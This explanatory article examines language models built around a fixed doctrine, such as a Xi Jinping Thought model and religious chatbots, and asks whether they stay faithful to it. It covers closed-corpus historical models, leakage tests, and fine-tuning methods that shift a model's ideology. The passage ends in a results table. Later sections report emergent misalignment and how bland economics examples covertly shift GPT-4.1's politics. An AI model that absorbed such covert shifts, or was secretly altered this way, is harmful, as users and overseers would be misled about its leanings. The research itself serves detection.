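# Language models trained on a fixed doctrine: whether they stay faithful, and how drift or hidden changes can be detected

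## What a doctrinal model is and what it would mean for it to be faithful

A doctrinal model is a language model built to answer in line with one body of teaching, such as a party's ideology or a church's doctrine. Its builders often work from a closed corpus, a fixed set of approved texts intended as the only source of the model's answers. Chinese state bodies have built such systems around the thought of President Xi Jinping, and companies and individual programmers have built others around Catholic teaching, the Quran and the Bhagavad Gita. Two separate questions arise about any such system: whether its answers agree with the doctrine, and whether it is still the same system that people consulted last month.

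### How a language model produces an answer

A language model predicts how a text will continue by computing a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Qin, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe such a model as an artificial neural network, usually with billions of weights or more, that learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input, and a press glossary, *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* (2026), defines them as the numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge.

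Training sets the weights. A program takes a passage, has the network predict each next word from the words before it, and compares the prediction with the actual next word. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. These adjustments are meant to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The value of −log p is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. The formula measures only how well the model predicts the text, whoever wrote it, and not whether the text is true or orthodox.

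To produce an answer, the software runs the trained model on the user's question to get a probability for each possible next word. It picks a word, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose that after the words "the fast ends at" a model gives "sunset" a probability of 90% and "nightfall" 10%. About one answer in ten will then contain "nightfall", although the model's weights are the same every time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors likely words. Lowering it from its neutral value of 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns 90% and 10% into roughly 99% and 1%. Raising it above 1 narrows the gap.

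Because of this randomness, two different answers to the same question do not prove that anyone has changed the system. A model that gives the approved answer 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of giving it twenty times in a row.

The deployer, meaning whoever runs the model for users, also controls several things besides the weights that affect the answer a user sees. It can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that is placed before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. It can add retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in a document store and passes them to the model along with the question. It can also add output filters, which check a draft answer and can block or replace it before it reaches the user.

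### Where the doctrine can sit

A builder can put a doctrine in four places. The most thorough option is the original training text, which means training a new model only on approved writings so that every weight derives from them. Few doctrines have enough text for this.

Fine-tuning is the cheaper option. The builder takes a base model, a general model already trained on a broad range of text, and trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This shifts the weights towards the doctrine but does not erase what the base model learned earlier.

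Putting the doctrine in either of the other two places leaves the model's weights unchanged. With a document store, a search program selects passages of doctrine for each question and gives them to the model. Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant, answers from a library of Church documents. With standing instructions, the doctrine may be a page of text in the system prompt that tells the model what to teach and in whose voice. Quartz mentions a product called Text with Jesus, in which ChatGPT writes the replies of an avatar of Christ, presumably guided largely by instructions of this sort.

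Builders can combine the four methods. The combination determines how much of an answer comes from the approved texts and how much from the base model's general training text, which no religious or party authority approved.

### The model for Xi Jinping Thought

Press accounts of the best-known doctrinal model are often unclear on this point. In May 2024 the China Cyberspace Research Institute, which is under the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced a model for Xi Jinping Thought, the president's official political philosophy. Zhuang reported in *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* that the model's core content was this philosophy and other cyberspace themes in line with the government's narrative. TechRadar's *China launches LLM based on Xi Jingping Thought* called it "a closed model trained on select approved materials".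 A reader could easily conclude from these accounts that the training text contained only this material.

The chatbot's training went beyond the approved texts. According to Butts, in *New Chinese chatbot was trained on President Xi Jinping's philosophies on socialism*, the institute started from a "registered domestic open source commercial pre-trained language model", which Butts does not name. The institute then added the approved texts to this general base model. In these reports, "closed" means that the institute kept the system to itself, not that the corpus was closed.

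The added texts came in seven databases. The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* reported that the regulator supplied six of them, mostly on information technology, and that Xi Jinping Thought was the seventh. Butts lists four of the six, which hold general, "dynamic", journal and report material on internet affairs. Table.Media (2024) described the system as an aid for tasks such as navigating databases, in which Xi's philosophy plays "only a secondary role". That is hard to reconcile with Zhuang's account of the core content. The list of databases supports Table.Media's description, but it doesn't show how much text each database holds or how strongly each affects the answers.

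It is also unclear whether the institute fine-tuned the model on the doctrine or had it retrieve passages from a database. The reports describe training, which would mean fine-tuning. But the announcement, as The Independent quotes it, invited users to choose among categories of knowledge bases when they asked a question, which makes more sense if the system retrieves passages from the database the user picks. The institute may well have done both.

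The model was for internal use. Its stated purpose was to demonstrate applications in cybersecurity and IT research, and it could answer questions, outline reports, summarise, and translate between Chinese and English. The institute planned to run it on its own dedicated server. Danshyna (2024), in *Trained on «Xi Jinping's opinion». China launches new chatbot*, reported that a wider release would come later. Press coverage appears to stop that same month, and as of October 2026 it is unclear whether the institute released the model more widely, kept it internal or abandoned it.

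Another state body, the news agency Xinhua, has since built a much larger product with a similar aim, Xinhua Yudian ("Xinhua lexicon"), which it launched in June 2026. There is no sign that it was developed from the institute's model. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026) put the planned investment at over 1.1 billion yuan and noted that officials could use the system to check that they were quoting Xi correctly. Xinhua's *主动拥抱人工智能时代的积极尝试* (2026) describes a corpus of several hundred billion characters, large-scale fine-tuning, and a rule base built to guard against ideological and other risks. The corpus is approved but not closed, since Xinhua's *新华语典，重磅发布！* (2026) says it will grow as the agency releases new material.

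The clearest published account of how to build such a model comes from a smaller project at South-Central Minzu University, which built a model to teach the party's doctrine of a single Chinese national community. The researchers started from Qwen2-7B, a general model with about seven billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 13.2 million characters of party theory on ethnic affairs, textbook material and history, 44.1 million characters of regulations and academic papers, about 40 million characters from official and other websites, and 10,000 question-and-answer pairs. They trained the base model further on raw text, fine-tuned it on instructions, and added retrieval. The university claims that its corpus effectively solved the problem of guiding the model's values at the root. Yet the whole collection has fewer than 100 million characters, a tiny amount compared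 with the general text used to train any such base model.

Religious developers also build on general-purpose models. Quartz reports that Gloo, an American faith-technology company, built its Christian model, Kallm, on DeepSeek, a general model from China. Any Christian teaching Gloo added was therefore added to weights that a secular developer had already trained for other purposes.

### Three tests of fidelity

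Fidelity is the agreement of a model's answers with the doctrine, and it takes in which questions the model presents as settled, which it presents as open, and which text it follows where two texts conflict. It is a different property from truth, since a model can report a false doctrine with perfect fidelity. Three tests make the idea precise enough to measure:

1. The answer agrees with the approved texts.
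2. Where the doctrine leaves a question open, the answer leaves it open too.
3. Where approved texts conflict, the answer resolves the conflict as the doctrine resolves it.

A hypothetical small church has two approved texts, a Charter and a later Commentary. Under the Charter, members must fast every Friday until sunset. Under the Commentary, the fast lasts until nightfall. The church follows the Charter wherever the two differ. Neither text mentions travellers, and the church has always let travelling members decide for themselves.

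A user asks the church's model whether the Friday fast is compulsory, and the model replies that it is a voluntary custom. That answer fails the first test, as would a reply that members disagree about it, because the texts settle the question. Another user asks whether travellers must fast, and the model replies that they are exempt. This church has no such exemption, so the answer fails the second test, even though it is humane and sounds right. Many real religions do exempt travellers, which is probably how the rule got into the base model. A third user asks when the fast ends, and the model replies "at nightfall" and quotes the Commentary word for word. The answer fails the third test, even though the quotation is accurate and the source is on the approved list.

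Failures of the third kind are the easiest to miss, since a user who checks the reference will find that it is correct. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* reports similar documented cases in which Gita GPT, a real chatbot for the Bhagavad Gita, condoned killing in defence of one's dharma, or duty, and cited passages of the scripture in support. Whether those answers were unfaithful depends on how a given Hindu tradition reads the passages alongside the rest of its texts, so a program that only checks citations cannot decide it.

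Existing benchmarks mostly address the first test. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes C-Eval, a set of 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 disciplines, including Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. On a multiple-choice question, a model gets no credit for recognizing that the texts do not settle the matter unless that is one of the options. A model can also show high agreement without any doctrinal training. Quartz reports that when Christian groups began to score general chatbots on "theological reliability", DeepSeek ranked first in one evaluation.

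The second and third tests require somebody with authority over the doctrine to state which questions are open and which text prevails when texts conflict, because the corpus alone may not contain this information. The imagined church has an explicit precedence rule. Where a real tradition has no such rule, or has two schools that each claim one, the third test has no single right answer, and an evaluator who scores it anyway is taking sides.

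Because a model samples its answers at random, its fidelity also depends on how often it answers correctly. It may resolve the conflict over sunset correctly nine times in ten, and whether that is good enough depends on the use. A single answer is weak evidence of whether a model is faithful or has changed.

### Change and infidelity

Drift is an unintended change in a model's answers. Covert alteration is a deliberate change to a deployed system that its users are not told about. Both are changes over time, whereas infidelity is a mismatch between the model's answers and the doctrine, which can be present from the first day.

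Suppose the church's model has given "nightfall" as the end of the fast ever since its launch. A user who compares its answers from the first week with today's will correctly find no difference, even though the model was never faithful. Suppose instead that the model has been faithful, and the church replaces its base model with a newer one. The wording of every answer changes, but the system stays faithful because all the answers still pass the three tests.

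A user sees the same changed answer whether or not anyone intended the change. The change is drift if the new base model introduces the exemption for travellers without anyone at the church meaning it to, and covert alteration if an official secretly adds a line to the system prompt to make the model grant the exemption. Deployers also make silent updates, which are undisclosed changes that affect the answers, whatever the motive, and many of these are ordinary maintenance.

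Doctrines also change. If the church amends its Charter but doesn't update the model, a faithful model becomes unfaithful even though the model itself hasn't changed. Similarly, Xinhua Yudian's corpus keeps growing, and the system would become unfaithful if its answers stayed the same after the agency published a new formulation.

### The claim that the corpus is enough

In its announcement, the Chinese institute claimed that the "professionalism and authority" of the corpus "ensure the professional quality" of whatever the model generates (Zhuang's translation). Most builders of doctrinal models make some form of this claim. The institute was speaking of quality in general, but applied to fidelity, the claim is that if the approved texts are authoritative, the model's answers will agree with the doctrine.

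There is a serious argument for training a model only on approved text. The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model* points out that even leading models with strong safeguards still produce unwanted output under fairly simple attacks, and suggests that the best remedy seems to be limiting the training material, though this reduces performance somewhat. A model is less likely to produce heresy if its training text contained none. But the argument applies in full only if all of the training text is approved. The institute started with a general base model, so it added its corpus to unapproved material instead of replacing that material.

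The main objection is to the method itself and would hold even for a perfectly pure corpus. Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich who specialises in AI, told Scientific American that a chatbot remixes the words of its corpus according to what is likely to come next. "That's not the same as understanding and explaining a doctrine," she said. Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of theology and computer science, warned in the same article that chatbots trained on religious texts will invent material, and that believers may mistake it for scripture. On this view, an authoritative corpus makes an answer more likely to sound authoritative, but someone still has to check whether the answer is faithful.

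The institute's parent body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, does check the answers of other developers' models. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 Financial Times report that the regulator was making companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba submit their models to a review, in which officials put long lists of questions to each model and examined the responses. Those companies had not trained their models on an approved corpus, so the practice does not refute the institute's claim. But the regulator already had a way to test that claim on the institute's own model, and the press accounts of the launch mention no such test.

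## Training a model from scratch on a closed corpus

No party or church appears to have published a language model trained from scratch on its own writings alone, so the argument for a pure corpus has not been tested directly. The closest examples are models that researchers have trained only on old books and newspapers. Their builders admit any text written before a chosen year, whatever it teaches, so the corpus is closed by date rather than by doctrine. These models still show how well a builder can keep outside material out of the training data, and how much text a model needs when it has no other source.

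### Building TypewriterLM

TypewriterLM, released in June 2026, is one of the best documented of these models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained it on about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Scanned books from Harvard's libraries make up 97.7% of the corpus, and the rest comes from British Library books, parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers, London trial records and a few small collections.

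Optical character recognition (OCR) turns scanned pages into text, but it makes many mistakes on old print. The team kept only the Harvard books with an OCR quality score above 92 and removed paragraphs shorter than 100 characters from them. It also deleted ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' imprint lines.

The team next built a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Existing tokenizers take their vocabulary from modern text, so the new one used 32,000 tokens drawn from the old corpus. The team then trained a network of 7.24 billion weights, copying the design of Meta's Llama 3 but none of its weights. Training covered about 140 billion tokens, or roughly 2.6 passes through the corpus.

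A model at this stage can only continue a text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on examples of questions with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. People alive today or current language models normally write those answers, and either would have introduced modern words and ideas. Luo and colleagues instead used what they call lexically grounded instruction tuning, in which each example answer draws on one passage from before 1913. A checking program accepts an answer only if every word in it appears either in the passage or on a short list of function words, such as "the", "thou" and the pronouns. Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. The program allows some changes of word ending and some corrections of OCR errors.

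This rule restricts the words in an answer but not its meaning. If a passage states that the Charter prevails over the Commentary, an answer stating that the Commentary prevails over the Charter would pass because it uses the same words. The rule also applies only to the training examples, so the trained model can use any word it has learned.

The first set had 1,000 such examples. A variant added 30 longer dialogues, half from old works in dialogue form, such as catechisms, and half from parliamentary debates. Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for the 1,000 answers, and human annotators checked the questions for later knowledge. The team then trained a copy of TypewriterLM to write questions and kept 287,860 further pairs that a language-model judge found coherent. Modern models therefore influenced the questions and the selection of pairs, although the answers' wording is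 old.

The restriction seems to have done little harm to TypewriterLM's answers. On 376 prompts that a historical model could plausibly answer, TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a similar model tuned on answers that modern models wrote freely. But GPT-1900 has fewer than half as many weights, so the restriction may have done more harm than this result suggests.

### Testing whether the cutoff holds

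A model that has read nothing after 1913 should find later events surprising. Luo and colleagues measured this with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. They gave the model a description of each event with its year and calculated the surprise in bits per byte:

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a description is the sum of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Dividing the NLL by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing again by the description's length in bytes makes it comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. For example, a 100-byte description with an NLL of 85.6 has a surprise of 85.6 / (100 × ln 2), or about 1.235 bits per byte.

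TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events before its cutoff and 1.604 on descriptions of later events. Over 100 bytes, the difference of 0.369 adds up to about 37 bits, which makes a typical description of a later event more than 100 billion times less probable than an equally long description of an earlier one. A modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no such rise in the decades after 1913. Luo and colleagues report a higher before-and-after ratio for Llama than for TypewriterLM (1.42 against 1.30), but Llama's ratio uses its own cutoff of 2023 and rests on only 38 later events.

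The team also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. An answer counted as strictly correct if it gave the right year and an accurate detail that was not in the question. The version of TypewriterLM tuned on the larger set of examples gave strictly correct answers for 6.2% of events before 1914 and 0.1% of later ones. The low rate for later events is only limited evidence against leakage, because a model that cannot recall most of what it has read will also fail to recall most of what has leaked into its training data.

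*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) provides better evidence that the corpus causes the surprise. Liu trained a model on 12,262 classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840, then tested it on court annals compiled between 1914 and 1927. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For modern general-purpose models, the ratio was about 1.00. When Liu trained smaller models on different versions of the corpus, adding later court records lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. However, the rise in surprise began in the 1820s, two decades before the intended cutoff, because the court chronicles in the corpus mostly stop at 1820. The test therefore measures which sources a model was trained on and can't confirm an exact cutoff date.

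### How later knowledge leaks in

Leakage is the entry of material from outside the intended corpus. Much of it comes from the libraries and scanning companies that preserved the old texts. Luo and colleagues note that an earlier model trained on London texts of 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Catalogues cause less visible leakage because they may date a whole series by its first volume. TypewriterLM stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because its corpus included a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. A previous version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the team traced this to a congressional journal that started in 1789.

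Editors also add later material to old books, and Liu's corpus still contains a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. His first attempt at a cutoff had failed much worse. It dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, so the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, were assigned to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model the Qing reign names up to the one in use in 1840, it added the next one, which came into use after that date.

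The best-known leak of later information is in Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. The text of *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) attributes this knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion weights, but the caption to the published exchange names the larger model. The larger model also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford blame imperfect filtering. They searched the corpus with a program that looked for documents with anachronistic phrases, and it missed enough of them for the model to learn these facts.

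Instruction tuning can also introduce material from outside the corpus. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade Talkie's answers and trained Talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this inevitably makes its behaviour anachronistic. After this training, the smaller version wrote in listicles. Transcription can introduce outside material too. They found that modern image-reading models make fewer errors than older OCR but insert modern facts into old pages.

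Careful work can keep leaks of later text small. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and estimated that later text from the one library that supplied clean transcriptions made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. Catalogue dates had not flagged any of 13 scans from a collection of modern editions. According to the lead author of Ranke-4B, a family of historical models from Zurich, the team drops documents of doubtful date and assumes the latest date where several are possible (forum exchange, vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). Surprise tests cannot replace such checks. Liu's audit of the Chinese corpus found at least four whole books from after the cutoff, and none of his tests on the model revealed them.

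Leaks would be harder to catch in a doctrinal corpus than in one limited by date. An auditor looking for text that is too recent can search for ISBNs (the numbers that identify modern books), the reign names of later emperors or the word "Gestapo", but unapproved teaching contains no such marker. An editor's preface to a church decree may express the editor's own theology in the same vocabulary as the decree, and a refutation of a heresy usually quotes the heresy. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their tests, which would miss social values from after 1913.

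### How much text a model needs

Models trained only on old text are also weaker than modern ones. Luo and colleagues compared several on ARC, a set of school science questions with an easier and a harder part, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Training text | Weights | ARC, easier | ARC, harder | HellaSwag |
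|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Part of the gap comes from the modern wording of the questions. When the team rewrote some of the HellaSwag scenes in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Qwen was still well ahead, even though it has about half as many weights. Levine and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a model on modern web text with the same design as Talkie and the same amount of computation. The modern model scored higher on average, although removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge. The two models scored similarly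 on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

A more serious problem for doctrinal corpora is their small size. A common rule of thumb, which Kocur takes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and others, is to use about 20 training tokens per weight. Suppose a church has 26,000 approved documents, about the size of Magisterium AI's library, averaging 10,000 tokens each. The corpus then holds 260 million tokens, enough under this rule for a model with 13 million weights. TypewriterLM has more than 550 times as many weights but answers only 6.2% of history questions correctly under the strict criterion. A historical model with 340 million weights answered one of 492 questions correctly.

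Apart from Xinhua's, other doctrinal collections are no larger. The Buddhist and Daoist canons in Liu's corpus total 177 million characters, which at one token per character would be enough to train a model with about 9 million weights. The corpus that South-Central Minzu University assembled for its model of party doctrine would support about 5 million. Xinhua's several hundred billion characters could in principle train a model larger than TypewriterLM, but the agency describes fine-tuning rather than training from scratch.

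The rule is a guide to using computing power well, not a hard limit. Liu gave his model 983 million weights, about 16 times what the rule recommends for his 1.24 billion tokens, and trained it on the text 4.8 times over. Many churches have clean digital editions, which also helps. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw OCR output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. But even if clean text counted three times over, the imagined church would have enough for only 39 million weights under the rule.

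Training on the corpus repeatedly lets the model learn constructions and facts that it only partly picked up before, but each extra pass helps less. Kocur trained Polish models of 47, 107 and 349 million weights and found that adding weights improved predictions about twice as much as a second pass did. A model the size of TypewriterLM would need about 557 passes over the church's library to reach 20 tokens per weight, and it would probably have memorised much of the text long before then. More passes also can't add what the library lacks, such as the ordinary ways people phrase questions, or anything about a technology that the documents never mention. This is why builders of doctrinal models start from a base model and accept the unapproved material that comes with it.

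### A closed corpus has many voices

Even with enough approved text, a builder would not get a model that answers consistently, because training rewards the model for reproducing disagreements in the text. Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages on a question, and the answer is yes in 70 and no in 30. If the model gives "yes" the probability q, its average penalty in training is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q = 0.7. A model that has learned the corpus perfectly will therefore answer yes about seven times in ten.

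A model trained on a doctrine can therefore favor what the texts repeat most over what the doctrine treats as authoritative. In the imagined church, the Charter's "sunset" takes precedence over the Commentary's "nightfall". But if the Charter mentions sunset once while the Commentary and eighteen sermons repeat "nightfall", a model trained on these texts will probably answer "nightfall" nearly every time. The corpus also includes the sentence that gives the Charter precedence, but the model is trained only to predict that sentence, like any other.

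Historical corpora contain conflicts of this kind. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions drawn from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. One question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British official, was to the emergence of Western education in India. An 1882 government commission credited his advocacy with deciding the matter in favour of English. In 1922, the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu replied that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, well before Macaulay's memorandum. Both texts predate Talkie's cutoff, so the cutoff doesn't settle which answer is correct. Each question in the test therefore specifies whose view the model should give.

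Talkie ranked first of seven models when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers, but it did much worse when it had to write its own. On tasks such as writing a passage to fit a particular author or character, the tuned version scored 32.9, against 71.7 for GPT-5.6 and 71.4 for GPT-6 Astra, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. The modern models are far more capable in general, and they also had faults, such as a tendency to make women in nineteenth-century fiction exaggeratedly pious. Still, they were better at writing as a specified author of the period than Talkie, which was trained almost entirely on old text. Underwood and colleagues point out that training only on old text does not guarantee that a model will learn the differences within it.

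Few studies directly test the opinions these models express. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave Talkie and GPT-5.5 twelve moral questions adapted from old opinion surveys, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. Because a model's position can vary between samples, they sampled each model repeatedly and chose one reference answer per question, giving priority to the model's most frequent position. Each of the 240 participants talked to one of the models and tried to predict some of its answers. Participants who talked to Talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while those who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered theirs only slightly, from 5.54 to 5.39.

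People evidently found Talkie's answers different from modern ones. But the experiment measured the participants' views of the past, and Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to such a model cannot establish what people of the period believed. The experiment also fixed one answer per question, so a view Talkie gave 55% of the time would look the same as one it gave 95% of the time.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules"* (2025) compared attitudes across decades by fine-tuning models on novels published between 1950 and 2019. The share of responses that portrayed women as leaders rose from 8% with novels from the 1950s to 22% with novels from the 2010s. The novels affected the answers, but the models had already been trained on other text, so the study doesn't test training on a closed corpus.

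The strongest claims concern Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion weights each and training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) says that such models "more reliably reproduce period-specific beliefs, uncertainties, and normative judgments". It offers no measurements to support this, and there appears to be no published test of Ranke-4B's opinions against surveys or other records of what people thought. It also reports a colleague's warning that such models inherit the biases of what archives happened to preserve and digitise.

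The project invited readers to imagine interviewing thousands of educated people from 1913. A forum post, *On what data is it trained?*, objected that a corpus of everything written up to 1913 could go back as far as Homer, and so would not represent the views of 1913 in particular. The objection is stronger for an old church, whose library may hold centuries of rulings that later ones replaced. Unless someone marks or removes the replaced rulings, a model trained on the whole library will learn them along with the current ones.

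## Adding a doctrine to an existing model by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives a builder more control over conflicting texts than training directly on a library of texts does, because someone writes or selects every example. A church that has replaced an old ruling can leave out that ruling and include twenty questions whose answers state the current one. Experiments since 2024 show that fifty to a few thousand examples can change a model's answers on many subjects, including some the examples don't mention.

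### Supervised examples

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a question with the answer the model should give. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) made such pairs from the recorded positions of American politicians. One position was "Abolish the death penalty." The researchers had an OpenAI model rephrase it as "I believe the death penalty should be abolished" and write a matching question, "What is your stance on the death penalty?"

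Training then works much as it did for the base model, except that the program usually scores only the tokens of the answer, since the model needs to learn to answer questions, not ask them. Training changes weights that the model also uses to answer other questions, so those answers can change too.

Many builders adjust only a small set of added weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a correction to it:

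W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. This is why Paschalides and colleagues could train models of up to eight billion weights on one modest graphics card.

### Preference pairs

Preference training adds a bad answer to each good one used in supervised training, so the model also learns what to avoid. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used this method to give models a political leaning. One instruction is to analyze President Biden's effect on the American economy and society. In the right-leaning set, the preferred answer describes "a multitude of devastating consequences that have harmed millions of Americans", and the rejected answer says that his policies have improved millions of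 lives.

Their training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p₁ / q₁) − ln(p₂ / q₂) ] )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities it gave them before training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and Agiza and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start both logarithms are zero, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred answer 22,000 times more probable and the rejected one 22,000 times less probable. The bracket is then about 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. In an answer of 200 tokens, a factor of 22,000 is a change of only about 5% per token.

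Preference pairs suit a doctrine with rules of precedence. For the question about when the fast ends, the imagined church could mark "sunset" as the preferred answer and "nightfall" as the rejected one, even though the "nightfall" answer quotes the Commentary accurately. In another pair, it could prefer an answer that leaves travellers to decide for themselves over one that exempts them. But the formula rewards only the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so the loss also falls if both become less probable and the rejected one drops faster. The model may then be moving towards a third answer that nobody wrote.

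### Early demonstrations

Agiza and colleagues took posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with American conservatives, and from Democratic-leaning sections of Reddit. They used Llama3-70B, a large general model, to discard posts without a clear ideology and write an instruction that each remaining post could answer. This gave 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. The same model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers for the preference sets, which had 2,800 and 2,300 examples.

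The researchers trained two smaller models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured their political leaning with the Political Compass questionnaire and with GPT-4, which scored answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The models moved in the intended direction, but fine-tuning on the unstructured text without instructions worked poorly. Models trained on the posts also picked up their style, including lower-case fragments and loose arguments, while training on the preference sets produced more orderly prose. The evidence is narrow, however, because GPT-4 scored only answers about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology.

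Llama3-70B wrote the preferred answers, so the smaller models learned what a general model produces when prompted to argue for a party. The party approved none of those answers. A church that generated its examples this way would be training its model on another model's version of its teaching.

Paschalides and colleagues collected 250,760 statements by 447 politicians and sorted the politicians into five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, according to the bills they had co-sponsored. They then trained a separate model for each position, first on a broad left, centre or right set and then on the narrower set for that position. Their examples covered answering questions, ranking statements, filling gaps in party manifestos and identifying the subjects of bills in Congress.

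Fine-tuning separated distant positions well. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the gap between the progressive-left and centrist models was 7.38. When the researchers instead instructed models without this training to take each position, the gap was only 2.44. But the gap between the fine-tuned progressive-left model and the neighbouring left-wing model was about 1, too small to distinguish from chance.

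In one of their tests, instructions separated two similar political positions better than fine-tuning did. Each model decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills, and the researchers scored its choices as they had scored politicians' choices, from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Real progressive-left and left-wing politicians averaged 0.11 and 0.25. Llama-3 scored 0.11 and 0.22 when instructed to take each position, but 0.26 and 0.28 after fine-tuning, which almost erased the difference. Doctrinal models could have the same problem, because two schools within one church usually agree on most things and differ on a few rulings.

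### What 200 economics answers did to GPT-4.1

Later researchers studied how far the effects of training on one subject spread to others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) credits a 2024 study by Chen and others with showing that openly political examples change a model's answers on other political topics, and a 2026 study by Terry with finding the same for preferences about sports teams. The best-known case of such spread is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated tasks. Other groups have since reproduced it in several model families and with other data, such as bad medical advice.

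Graham and colleagues tested whether respectable examples could have a similar effect. They prepared three sets of answers to 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base, all in dry academic prose. On the tax question, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, the left-leaning one favours taxing capital and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. The researchers used keyword searches and manual review to confirm that the answers kept to economics, and the answers also passed moderation checks. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set, making four passes over the data.

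To measure the effect, they put questions on other subjects to the model before and after training. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift for a question was

Δ = mean score after training − mean score before training

with both means taken over repeated answers to the same question. If the answers averaged 0.60 before training and 0.35 after it, the shift is −0.25, a move to the right. Averaging over the questions in each category gave these results:

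| Category | Right-leaning set | Left-leaning set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Philosophy of education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
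| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Moral foundations | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
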